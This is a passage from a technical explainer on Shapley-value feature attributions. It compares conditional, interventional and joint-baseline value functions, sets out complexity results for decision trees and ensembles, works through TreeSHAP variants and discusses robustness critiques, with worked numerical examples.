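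$$\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x_S,x_{\bar S})}.$$

This is the inverted density ratio from the stability theory, with the joint density in the denominator. Whitehouse and colleagues call their condition on this ratio mild, but it requires the average of the squared ratio to be finite. For two standardised Gaussian features, that is true only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5.

With a fixed model, the interventional rule needs neither the regression nor the ratio, because the analyst can run the model on any splice. Gnasso compared the two rules on the fixed model f = 2x₁ + x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and the unused x₂. The conditional importances of x₁ and x₂ are 2.72 and 1.28, and the interventional ones are 4 and 0. In 60 repetitions, the conditional test always found x₂ important, while the interventional test did so 5% of the time, which is the intended false-alarm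 rate. For both x₁ and x₂, the interventional intervals contained their true values 90% of the time, compared with 77% and 70% for the conditional intervals.

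## Decision trees: a proven gap in computational cost

Faster estimation methods could make conditional values nearly as fast to compute as interventional ones, but there is a mathematical limit on how fast exact values can be computed. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk and colleagues show that baseline and interventional values for decision trees take polynomial time in settings where conditional values are NP-hard or #P-hard. Complexity theory uses these terms to classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input.

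### Polynomial time, NP-hard and #P-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For example, if the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of features, doubling the features multiplies the steps by eight. Going through every coalition does not take polynomial time, because each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions.

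NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check when given a solution. One example is whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false values for its variables. Checking one choice is easy, but 50 variables allow about 10^15 choices. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

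#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these. It is also NP-hard, because a count shows whether there are any solutions.

These labels describe exact answers in the worst case. Many individual cases may be easy, especially with few features.

### The results for trees and linear models

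Marzouk and colleagues' main results cover decision trees, regression ensembles (which add up the outputs of many trees) and linear regression. They consider several kinds of data distribution, including empirical distributions, which make every row of a dataset equally likely, and hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model generates the features in a fixed order while moving between hidden states, and each feature's probabilities depend on the current state.

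| Value function | Independent features | Empirical distribution | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Conditional | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |

The entry for conditional values under an empirical distribution understates the known hardness, because Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved that this case is #P-hard. The same proof applies to the last column, since a hidden Markov model can represent any dataset by using its hidden state to record the values generated so far.

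### How the fast algorithm avoids listing coalitions

The polynomial-time proof uses weighted automata, which compute a number by multiplying a chain of matrices, one for each feature:

$$f(x)=\alpha^{\top}A_1(x_1)\,A_2(x_2)\cdots A_d(x_d)\,\beta.$$

Here α and β are fixed lists of numbers, and the value of feature j selects the matrix A_j(x_j). A decision tree fits this form if the automaton keeps one number per leaf. Each number starts at 1 and becomes 0 when a feature value rules out that leaf. After the last feature, only one number is still 1, and β multiplies it by that leaf's prediction. For a regression ensemble, the automaton keeps one number for each leaf of every tree.

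Other automata supply the rest of the interventional formula. One gives the probability of a reference input. Another counts the known features, because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. A third builds the spliced input, taking each feature from the explicand if it is known and from the reference input otherwise.

Combining them gives a single chain with one matrix M_j(s_j, x′_j) per feature, where s_j records whether feature j is known and x′_j is its reference value. The attribution requires a sum over all coalitions and all reference inputs. Since each matrix depends on only one feature, the sum can move inside the product:

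$$\sum_{s,\,x'} M_1(s_1,x_1')\cdots M_d(s_d,x_d') = \prod_{j=1}^{d}\Bigl[\sum_{s_j,\,x_j'} M_j(s_j,x_j')\Bigr].$$

With 20 binary features, the left side has up to 4^20 terms, or about a trillion. The right side adds at most four matrices for each feature and multiplies the 20 sums.

This shows that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but Marzouk and colleagues did not try to make it fast. For d features, the automaton for the coalition weights alone has on the order of d³ states, or roughly 8,000 when d is 20, and combining automata multiplies their sizes.

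The conditional rule adds a factor of 1/p(x_S) for each coalition. The marginal p(x_S) is a chain of matrices, so it is easy to compute for one coalition. But its reciprocal generally does not split into one small matrix per feature, just as 1/(a + b) is not 1/a + 1/b.

The reciprocal does split if the features are independent, because p(x_S) is then a product of single-feature probabilities. Marzouk and colleagues also cite a positive result for conditional values when the features form a Markov chain, in which each feature depends only on the one before it. Then p(x_S) has one factor for each pair of consecutive known features, so its reciprocal is also a product.

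### Why each coalition's denominator matters

Under an empirical distribution, a single conditional value v(S) is quick to compute because it is the average output of the matching rows. Adding up these values over all coalitions is the hard part.

Interventional values avoid this difficulty because they are averages of baseline Shapley values, one per background row. The sum over coalitions therefore splits into a separate problem for each row, which is easy to solve when the model is a tree.

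Conditional values do not split this way. If m_S rows match the explicand on S, each has weight 1/m_S in v(S). This weight depends on how many other rows match, so no row's total contribution can be computed separately from the other rows.

A small example has three binary features and the model f = x₁. The explicand is (1, 1, 1), and the other two rows are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model outputs 1 only for the explicand, so v(S) = 1/m_S for every coalition S without x₁. We then add a fourth row, (0, 1, 1).

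| Known features | v(S) with three rows | v(S) with four rows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Conditional attribution to x₁ | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Interventional attribution to x₁ | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The new row has an output of 0, so it adds nothing to any numerator, but it changes all four conditional values by changing their denominators. Under the interventional rule, x₁ gets 0 when the baseline is the explicand's own row and 1 when it is any other row. The fourth row adds another 1 to the average and does not change the earlier rows' attributions.

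The proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues supports this explanation. It also uses a model that outputs a single feature, with a value of 1 only in the explicand's row. Knowing that feature always raises the value to 1, so its attribution is

$$\phi = 1-\sum_{S} c_S\,\frac{1}{m_S},$$

where c_S is the Shapley weight and the sum runs over coalitions of the other features. The model is trivial and every numerator is 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the denominators.

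Suppose a fast program could compute this attribution for any dataset. Adding one row that matches the explicand on all the other features would change every 1/m_S to 1/(m_S + 1), and adding two would change it to 1/(m_S + 2). Adding columns similarly separates coalitions of different sizes. Each modified dataset gives one linear equation, and solving the equations together gives the number of coalitions of each size that match exactly one row, exactly two rows, and so on. These counts make it easy to compute the number of ways to choose a set of rows and a set of features so that every chosen row agrees with the explicand on every chosen feature. That counting problem is #P-hard, so computing the attribution must be too.

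The proof applies to decision trees and to any other class with a model that depends on only one feature, so linear regression has the same gap.

Van den Broeck and colleagues' proof for naive Bayes models also uses a model that outputs one variable, here the class. It encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a feature, and the probabilities make v(S) close to 1 if the numbers in S add up to more than half the total, and close to 0 otherwise. If no equal split exists, exactly one coalition in each complementary pair has a value near 1, and the class variable's attribution is about 0.5. An equal split produces two complementary coalitions with values near 0, which raises the attribution. The attribution is about 0.5 for the numbers 1, 1 and 4, and about 0.58 for 1, 2 and 3, which can be split equally because 1 + 2 = 3.

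The effect can be tiny for a longer list. With 20 numbers, one split into two equal groups of ten changes the attribution by about 0.0000003. Computing the attribution precisely enough to detect this change is hard, but few users of explanations need that precision.

Conditional Shapley values under an empirical distribution are much easier to approximate than to compute exactly. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, sampling 10,000 random feature orders gives a standard error of at most 0.01. In practice, conditional values are difficult to estimate mostly because there are too few matching rows, not because exact computation is hard.

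### When the gap disappears

When the features are independent, the conditional and interventional rules give the same Shapley values, so neither can be easier to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing these values is then as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors.

The method gives each feature the explicand's value with probability t and otherwise draws it at random. The model's average output is then a weighted average of the values v(S), with weights that depend only on t and the size of S. Repeating the calculation for several values of t gives enough linear equations to find the total of v(S) for each coalition size. One feature's attribution takes 2d averages, or 40 for 20 features, instead of values for a million coalitions.

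Average outputs are easy to compute for decision trees, regression ensembles and linear regression. Computing them is #P-hard for a logistic regression that outputs a probability, even if all inputs are equally likely. The log odds of the same model are linear in the features, so computing each feature's interventional attribution takes one multiplication. Exact attributions for a loan model can therefore be easy to compute if the bank explains the log odds of default, but hard if it explains the probability.

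Shapley values are linear in the model, so when a tree ensemble adds up its trees' scores, an analyst can explain each tree separately and add the attributions. Marzouk and colleagues prove that even single-baseline values are NP-hard to compute when the trees instead vote and the ensemble outputs the winning class.

The proof turns a logical formula of m clauses, all of which must be true, into an ensemble of trees. Each clause becomes one tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so the majority is 1 only if all m clauses are true. With an explicand of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, each coalition represents one assignment of true or false to the variables. The extra feature gets a positive attribution exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

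Computation is still manageable for a few voting trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes an algorithm for independent features that goes through every combination of one leaf from each tree. The number of combinations grows from 1,000 for three trees with ten leaves each to ten billion for ten such trees.

For neural networks with sigmoid units, Marzouk and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute even single-baseline values exactly, again under a standard conjecture. Their proof uses weighted voting games, in which parties with different numbers of votes try to reach a quota. Deciding whether a party's votes can ever change the outcome is computationally hard, and a small network can approximate the vote closely enough that one could read the answer from a single feature's attribution. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes guaranteed bounds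 on a network's exact Shapley values.

### Parallel computation and tensor networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) strengthened the positive result for interventional values. A tensor network represents a large table of numbers by linking many smaller ones. In a tensor train, the small tables form a single chain, like the matrices of an automaton. Computing interventional values is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, but not when both the model and the data distribution are tensor trains.

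Processors can also multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices in a chain in parallel, so a chain of 1,024 matrices shrinks to 512 after one round and to a single matrix after ten. Given enough processors, the time to compute interventional values grows only with the square of the logarithm of the input size. This result covers trees, regression ensembles and linear models under any tensor-train distribution, including hidden Markov models. It does not cover conditional values.

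The same paper studies binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Computing their interventional values is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. But if the width (the number of units per layer) is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time for any number of layers. The running time contains a factor of R^W, where W is the width and R is the number of activating inputs a unit needs to switch on. With R = 10, this factor is 1,000 for a width of three and 10^20 for a width of twenty, so the result helps only with very narrow networks.

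*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) extended this research to explanations other than Shapley values, such as small sets of features that are enough to determine a prediction.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, the tree explainer in the SHAP package, has a path-dependent version and an interventional version. The path-dependent version uses only the tree and the number of training rows that reached each node. It follows the explicand's branch when a split is on a known feature, and otherwise follows both branches and weights each by its share of the node's training rows.

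Lundberg and colleagues presented this procedure as a way to compute conditional expectations, but it only approximates them. Each branch weight is one node count divided by another, so the denominator is the number of rows that satisfied the splits above. This number is never zero for a node that training rows reached, but it can differ from the number of rows that match x_S, which is the count a conditional expectation requires.

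In the original four-cell table, where high income and the postcode usually occur together, a tree that splits only on income gives v(postcode) = 0.5, while the true conditional value is 0.9. The tree gives 0.5 because income is unknown, half the rows go down each branch, and knowing the postcode has no effect when the tree never splits on it.

A redundant split can change the result. Suppose another tree tests the postcode first and then income in both branches. It makes the same predictions, but the explicand's postcode now leads to a node where 90% of rows have a high income.

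| | Tree that tests only income | Tree that tests postcode, then income | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(postcode) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attribution to income | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attribution to postcode | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the tree tested the postcode below income, v(postcode) would stay at 0.5. Path-dependent values therefore depend on the tree's layout as well as on its predictions and the data. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges this inconsistency, but says the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast.

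Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example in which the tree does split on the known feature. The tree tests x₁ and then x₂, and only x₂ = 0 is known. Two of the three rows with x₂ = 0 also have x₁ = 0, so the x₁ = 0 branch should have weight 2/3. TreeSHAP gives it 1/2 because three of the six rows in the full dataset have x₁ = 0. Their hardness result implies that no correction could make the algorithm both exact for the conditional rule and polynomial-time, unless the standard conjectures are false.

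For the tree that tests only income, both versions of TreeSHAP give income 0.5 and the postcode 0, even though the two features are strongly correlated. This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

The path-dependent version is fast because each leaf's share of v(S) is a product with one factor per feature. For feature j and leaf ℓ, let a_jℓ be 1 if the explicand satisfies all the path's splits on that feature and 0 otherwise. Let b_jℓ be the product of the branch weights at those splits. If the leaf predicts ν_ℓ, then

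$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell}\nu_\ell\prod_{j\in S}a_{j\ell}\prod_{j\notin S}b_{j\ell}.$$

Features that the path never tests have a factor of 1, so only the features on the path matter. A leaf at depth six involves at most six features, even if the dataset has hundreds.

These products also make it easy to average over feature orders. Suppose every feature becomes known at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i becomes known at time t, each other feature is already known with probability t. The attribution is therefore

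$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}\nu_\ell\,(a_{i\ell}-b_{i\ell})\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[t\,a_{j\ell}+(1-t)\,b_{j\ell}\bigr]\,dt.$$

The integrand is a polynomial in t, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the exact integral. *QuadraSHAP* uses half as many points as there are distinct features on the path, rounded up, so a path with six features needs three points.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

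*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains the interventional version for one explicand, one background row and one tree at a time. Because Shapley values are linear, combining these results across trees and averaging them over background rows gives the final attributions.

If the explicand and the background row take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch. If they take different branches, it follows both, treating the feature as known on the explicand's branch and unknown on the background row's branch. Once a path has settled whether a feature is known, later splits on that feature have only one possible branch.

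Each leaf the algorithm reaches therefore requires some number a of features to be known and b to be unknown. For a leaf with prediction ν, the Shapley formula simplifies to

$$\nu\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each feature that must be known,}\qquad -\nu\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for each that must be unknown.}$$

The fraction in the first expression is the probability that, in a random order, the feature comes last among those that must be known and before all those that must be unknown. Adding the feature at that point makes the leaf reachable. Adding a feature in the second expression makes the leaf unreachable, so its contribution has a minus sign.

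Suppose a loan tree gives 40 points to applicants with a low income. Applicants with a high income get 80 points if their debt is low and 60 if it is high. The explicand has a high income and low debt, and the background row has a low income and high debt.

| Leaf | Must be known | Must be unknown | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | income, debt | – | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | income | debt | 30 | −30 |
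| 40 | – | income | −40 | 0 |
| Total | | | 30 | 10 |

The total of 40 is the difference between the two applicants' scores. The algorithm visits each leaf at most once and never evaluates coalitions separately. Unlike the path-dependent version, it gives the same attributions for any two trees that make the same predictions on all inputs.

### Running times

Sarpong and Commey give the original path-dependent algorithm's running time as O(TLD²) for an ensemble of T trees with at most L leaves each and depth D. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the time for one tree to O(LD), but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes that method's polynomial arithmetic as numerically unstable. The interventional calculation above updates at most D features at each leaf, so it takes at most about TLD steps for each background row.

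The following table gives approximate step counts for one explicand and 100 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of six. The counts leave out constant factors, so they show how the methods scale but not their exact speeds.

| Method | Growth | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, original | TLD² | 230,000 |
| Path-dependent, *Linear TreeShap* | TLD | 38,000 |
| Interventional, 100 background rows | 100 × TLD | 3.8 million |
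| Interventional, 10,000 background rows | 10,000 × TLD | 384 million |

The path-dependent version does not process background rows, because the node counts already summarise the training data. The running time of the interventional version in the SHAP package grows with the number of explicands multiplied by the number of background rows. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) estimated this time for a fraud-detection dataset, with the test set as explicands and the full training set as background, by extrapolating from runs with only ten background rows. Even for shallow trees, the estimate reached several days.

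The interventional rule does not require comparing every explicand with every background row. Many rows satisfy and fail the same splits on the way to a leaf, so they have the same effect there and an algorithm can count them together. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses these decision patterns instead of comparing individual rows.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an explicit formula for interventional values that uses the leaf predictions and the probabilities of the regions into which a tree divides the inputs. An analyst can estimate those probabilities once and reuse them for every explicand. The method first rewrites an ordinary tree so that all nodes at the same depth test the same condition. This can make the tree much larger, so the method is practical mainly when each tree uses only a few distinct features.

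## Joint Baseline Shapley: keeping the joint density and dropping the division

Interventional TreeSHAP is fast because it ignores dependence between features, but this means it runs the trees on inputs outside the data distribution. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues proposed Joint Baseline Shapley, a compromise that works for any model. The method fills in the unknown features from a baseline, then multiplies the model's output by the joint density of the resulting input. Unlikely combinations of feature values therefore count for little, and there is no need to compute the marginal density p(x_S).

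### The value function

With a baseline x′, the joint-baseline value function is

$$v_{J}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Its Shapley values are called Joint Baseline Shapley, or JBshap. They are the baseline Shapley values of the product f·p, so any general-purpose algorithm for baseline values can compute them. A random-baseline version averages over baselines drawn from a distribution p_b:

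$$v_{RJ}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_b}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\, p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The four-cell tables show how these values behave. The model outputs 1 for a high income and does not use the postcode. The explicand is a high earner from the postcode, and the baseline is a low earner from elsewhere.

| | Common postcode | Rare postcode |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(income) | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.482 = 0.482 |
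| v(postcode) | 0 | 0 |
| v(income, postcode) | 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 | 1 × 0.018 = 0.018 |
| Attribution to income | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attribution to postcode | 0.20 | −0.232 |

The exact conditional attributions are 0.3 and 0.2 in both tables. The joint-baseline attribution to postcode changes sign because high earners inside the postcode outnumber those outside it in the first table but are far outnumbered by them in the second.

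In return, errors in the probabilities have little effect. Overstating the joint probability of low earnings and the rare postcode by 0.002 cut the postcode's conditional value from 0.9 to 0.818. The same error has no effect on Joint Baseline Shapley, because the model outputs 0 for low earners. An error of that size in a high earner's cell would change one value by 0.002.

### Relation to the conditional rule

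Suppose p_b is uniform, with the constant density C₀ over the completions. The random-baseline value is then C₀ times the integral of f·p, which is the numerator of the conditional value. Therefore

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \frac{v_{RJ}(S)}{C_0\, p(x_S)}.$$

Yeh and colleagues print the divisor as p(x_S)/C₀, but it should be C₀ × p(x_S). When only the common postcode is known, income has two possible values, so C₀ is 1/2 and the random-baseline value is (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives the correct conditional value, 0.9. Dividing by the printed divisor, 0.5/0.5 = 1, would leave the value at 0.225.

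If the features are independent fair coin flips, C₀p(x_S) is the same for every coalition, and the two rules differ only in scale. In general, this factor varies between coalitions, so dropping it changes how the credit is split. A uniform baseline requires features with a limited range, because no uniform density covers the whole number line.

### Seven axioms and one value function

Yeh and colleagues also derive their value function from seven axioms. These restate familiar Shapley properties for a model and a density together:

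- **Linearity.** The value is linear in the model and in the density, so doubling either one doubles it.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that are interchangeable in the model, the density, the explicand and the baseline add the same amount to a coalition.
- **Dummy.** A feature that affects neither the model nor the density adds nothing.
- **Null.** The value of the empty coalition depends only on the model's output and the density at the baseline.
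- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- **Set relevance.** Only inputs with the explicand's values on S can affect v(S).
- **Robustness.** Changing the model's output at unlikely inputs has a limited effect, in a sense defined below.

For a coalition S, the proof replaces the model and the density with versions that always use the explicand's values on S. By set relevance, this leaves v(S) unchanged. The features in S no longer affect anything, so by the dummy axiom v(S) equals the value of the empty coalition. By the null axiom, that value depends only on f and p at the spliced input. Linearity makes it proportional to both, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

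The result supports the method less than it may seem, because two of the axioms already assume something close to f·p. Efficiency is defined in terms of that product. Linearity in the density rules out the baseline rule, which ignores the density, and the conditional rule, whose ratio stays the same when the density doubles. Someone who wants attributions that add up to a prediction has no reason to accept either axiom.

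### Estimating the density with a classifier

The joint-baseline rule needs one model run and one density value per coalition. The density can be unnormalised, because a constant factor scales every attribution equally and does not change their ranking.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones, a technique called noise-contrastive estimation. Let q be the density of the artificial inputs. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the ideal classifier gives an input the probability C(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) of being real. Solving for p gives

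$$p(x) = q(x)\,\frac{C(x)}{1-C(x)}.$$

If the classifier assigns an input a 90% probability of being real, the input's density is 9q. When q is constant, the odds C/(1 − C) are proportional to the density.

The method makes artificial inputs by taking real rows and setting a random group of features to the baseline. This trains the classifier on the kind of input it will later evaluate. However, q is not constant on these inputs, although the method treats it as constant. Setting every feature to the baseline turns any row into the baseline, so the baseline is heavily overrepresented. With the common-postcode table, the procedure produces the baseline (0, 0) 61% of the time and the explicand (1, 1) only 11% of the time. Both inputs have a true probability of 0.45, but the classifier's odds would make the explicand look more than five times as likely as the baseline.

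Drawing artificial inputs uniformly from all possible combinations would fix this for a small table, but with many features, nearly all such inputs would be obviously fake. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the resulting density-chasm problem, in which a classifier separates images from noise very accurately without learning much about the images. Such a classifier can still estimate the density badly, because outputs as close as 0.99 and 0.999 imply odds of 99 and 999.

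In their census experiment, Yeh and colleagues clip the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the odds numerically stable. This limits the largest density estimate to 9,801 times the smallest, so an input a million times less likely than the explicand would get a weight at least 100 times too large relative to the explicand's.

### Robustness to changes at unlikely inputs

Yeh and colleagues call a value function strongly T-robust if, for any two models f and g,

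$$|f(x)-g(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } x \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le T\varepsilon \ \text{ for all } S.$$

The condition lets the models differ by up to ε/p(x), so the allowed difference grows as inputs become rarer.

The joint-baseline value satisfies this with T = 1. The change in v(S) is |f − g| times p at the spliced input, which is at most ε by assumption. The average change over baselines is therefore also at most ε.

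For the conditional value with m possible completions, each term of the numerator can change by at most ε, so

$$|v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{p(x_S)}.$$

No single T covers every case, because p(x_S) can be arbitrarily small. With ε = 0.001, the largest possible changes in v(postcode) are:

| Value function | Common postcode | Rare postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-baseline | 0.001 | 0.001 |
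| Conditional | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Interventional | 0.011 | 0.28 |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The comparison makes the joint-baseline rule look better than it should, because the rule's values are on a smaller scale. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, its value for the rare postcode cannot exceed 0.002, the probability of a low earner living there. A change of 0.001 is half of that range, just as a change of 0.5 is half of the baseline value's range.

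Suppose the model's output for low earners in the rare postcode, who make up 0.2% of applicants, changes from 0 to 1. The explicand's baseline attributions go from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5, but its joint-baseline attributions change by only 0.001 each. The joint-baseline change is small because each attribution combines several coalitions, and the others involve far more common inputs. This protection would be weaker if the explicand were itself among the rarest inputs.

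Yeh and colleagues use an example to prove that the conditional rule fails their condition. Two features are independent standard Gaussians, and the model is f = x₁. A second model adds 1 to the output wherever x₂ equals a chosen extreme value. If that value is 4, the joint density there is at most about 0.00005, so the change has a size of at most about 0.00005 under the condition. But for an explicand with x₂ = 4, the conditional value of {x₂} rises from 0 to 1, so T would have to be about 19,000. If the chosen value is 5, T would have to be about 1.7 million.

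This is consistent with the theorem of Miroshnikov and colleagues that conditional attributions are stable on average over the data. If the altered region is widened to x₂ between 3.95 and 4.05, only 0.0013% of explicands fall inside it. The root-mean-square difference between the two models is then 0.004, and the difference between their lists of attributions is at most that large. Averaging cancels the small denominator, as it did for global importance, but an applicant inside the altered region still gets a very different explanation.

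*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) instead measures the change in the model by the largest difference between the two models at any input that can occur in the data, and proves that no conditional value changes by more than that. For baseline and interventional values, its bound requires the largest difference over all inputs, including impossible ones. In the Gaussian example, the model's output and the conditional value both change by 1, so by this measure the change is not amplified.

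The disagreement is therefore about how much a change at a rare but possible input should count. Yeh and colleagues discount it by the density. This makes sense if the model's behaviour at that input is an accident of training, but less sense if the input describes the person asking for the explanation.

### The census and ImageNet experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on census records, using a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared a model that depended on sex with an altered version that gave the same predictions for over 99% of test records. After the alteration, the importance of sex fell sharply under the baseline and interventional rules, and by more than half in two estimates of the conditional values, one from a surrogate and one from sampling. It fell only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley.

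The results agree with the theory, but the test favoured Joint Baseline Shapley. The same kind of density estimate determined which inputs counted as unlikely and supplied the method's weights, so the method gave less weight to the inputs where the models differed. The surrogate result came from altering the surrogate itself, so it shows the risk of trusting whoever trains the surrogate but little about exact conditional values.

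The second experiment explained an image classifier trained on 50 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for the density classifier. But computing the Shapley values then took about 1,800 seconds per image under every method, even with only ten random orders of the pixels. The quicker training therefore cuts the total time by 61% for one image but by only 3% for 50. Pretrained networks such as TabPFN have since let researchers estimate conditional values for tabular data without training a surrogate.

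To compare the quality of the attributions, Yeh and colleagues removed pixels from 50 images, starting with those that had the highest attributions. They recorded how quickly the model's output fell, and how quickly the output times the estimated density fell. The table gives the area under each curve. A smaller area means a faster fall, which counts as better.

| Method | Output × density | Output alone |
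|---|---|---|
| Joint-baseline | **0.207** | 0.549 |
| Baseline | 0.270 | **0.504** |
| Conditional, from a surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint-baseline attributions were best at finding the pixels that matter for f·p, and the baseline attributions were best at finding those that matter for f. The second column is more useful to someone who wants to know why the classifier recognised an alligator, and there the joint-baseline method barely beats the surrogate.

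Yeh and colleagues also took a shortcut in computing the joint-baseline values. They set v(S) to 0 for every coalition with fewer than 80% of the pixels, because images with many missing pixels have a very low density. A pixel therefore gets credit only when it is added in the last fifth of a random order. The attributions describe what happens when a nearly complete image loses a few more pixels, while ordinary Shapley values give equal weight to every coalition size.

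### What the attributions no longer explain

Joint-baseline attributions add up to the change in the product of output and density between the baseline and the input. For the high earner in the common postcode, they total 0.45, although the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. In the rare postcode, they total 0.018 for the same prediction. A bank therefore could not use them to divide the points a rejected applicant fell short by among the features.

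Features can receive nonzero attributions even when the model always gives the same output. If f = 1 everywhere, v(S) is the density of the spliced input. In the rare-postcode table, the attributions are then 0 for income and −0.48 for the postcode, because the applicant's postcode is rare. The dummy axiom permits this, since the postcode affects the density.

By linearity, adding 1 to every output of any other model also changes the postcode's attribution by −0.48. Two banks that use the same scoring model, one on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other on a scale from −50 to 50, would get different explanations. Under the three standard rules, a constant added to every score cancels in each marginal contribution.

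With continuous features, the values also depend on the units of measurement in a way that can reverse an attribution. Re-encoding a feature x as g(x) changes its density to

$$p_{g}(g(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars is harmless because it multiplies every density by the same constant. Switching to the logarithm of income multiplies each density by the income itself. Suppose income is the only feature, the model always outputs 1, and the baseline income of $30,000 has twice the density of the explicand's income of $90,000. Income then gets a negative attribution. On the logarithmic scale, the densities are in the ratio 30 × 2 to 90 × 1. The explicand now has the higher density, so income gets a positive attribution even though the model and the applicants are the same.

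*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that an invertible re-encoding can put the points of a continuous distribution in almost any order by density, so even a perfectly known density does not determine which inputs are unusual. Joint-baseline values also depend on the encoding. If the features are independent, replacing each value with its percentile makes the joint density 1 everywhere, and joint-baseline values become ordinary baseline values.

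Conditional values avoid this problem because the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The classifier's odds avoid it too, since they are a ratio of two densities, but they depend on how the analyst chooses to generate the artificial inputs.

### Taufiq and colleagues' critique

Taufiq and colleagues object that the joint-baseline rule explains the wrong function. Their example has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The product is

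$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The model uses only x₁, but the product of its output and the joint density depends only on x₂. Joint-baseline values therefore assign x₁ zero for every explicand. In a test, the random-baseline version ranked x₂ first for all 500 explicands.

This model's average output is infinite, so its interventional values, which Taufiq and colleagues use as the correct answer, do not exist for the full distribution. Limiting x₁ to a finite range fixes this, and the objection still holds.

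They also find the robustness condition too narrow. It applies only when two models differ by at most ε/p(x) at every input, so it guarantees nothing when the models agree throughout a likely region but differ by more than that outside it. They propose a second condition, which requires that if two models differ by at most δ inside a chosen region Z, their Shapley values differ by at most a fixed multiple of δ. The joint-baseline rule fails this condition because a large enough difference outside Z can change the values by more than that, even where the density is small. The conditional and interventional rules also fail it, because even the average output for the empty coalition includes inputs outside Z.

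### Interventional values restricted to likely inputs

Their alternative is the ManifoldShap method described earlier, which uses a classifier to discard splices outside Z. In the setting where the interventional rule draws background rows, the value function is

$$v_Z(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,\mathbb{1}\{(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl((x_S,x'_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr)}.$$

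The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output inside Z, so they are in the same units as the prediction.

The method satisfies the second robustness condition because it never uses an output from outside Z. If Z contains every input with a density above some threshold, it also satisfies Yeh and colleagues' condition, with T equal to 1 divided by the threshold. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no other way of averaging over Z alone comes closer to the interventional distribution in total variation distance.

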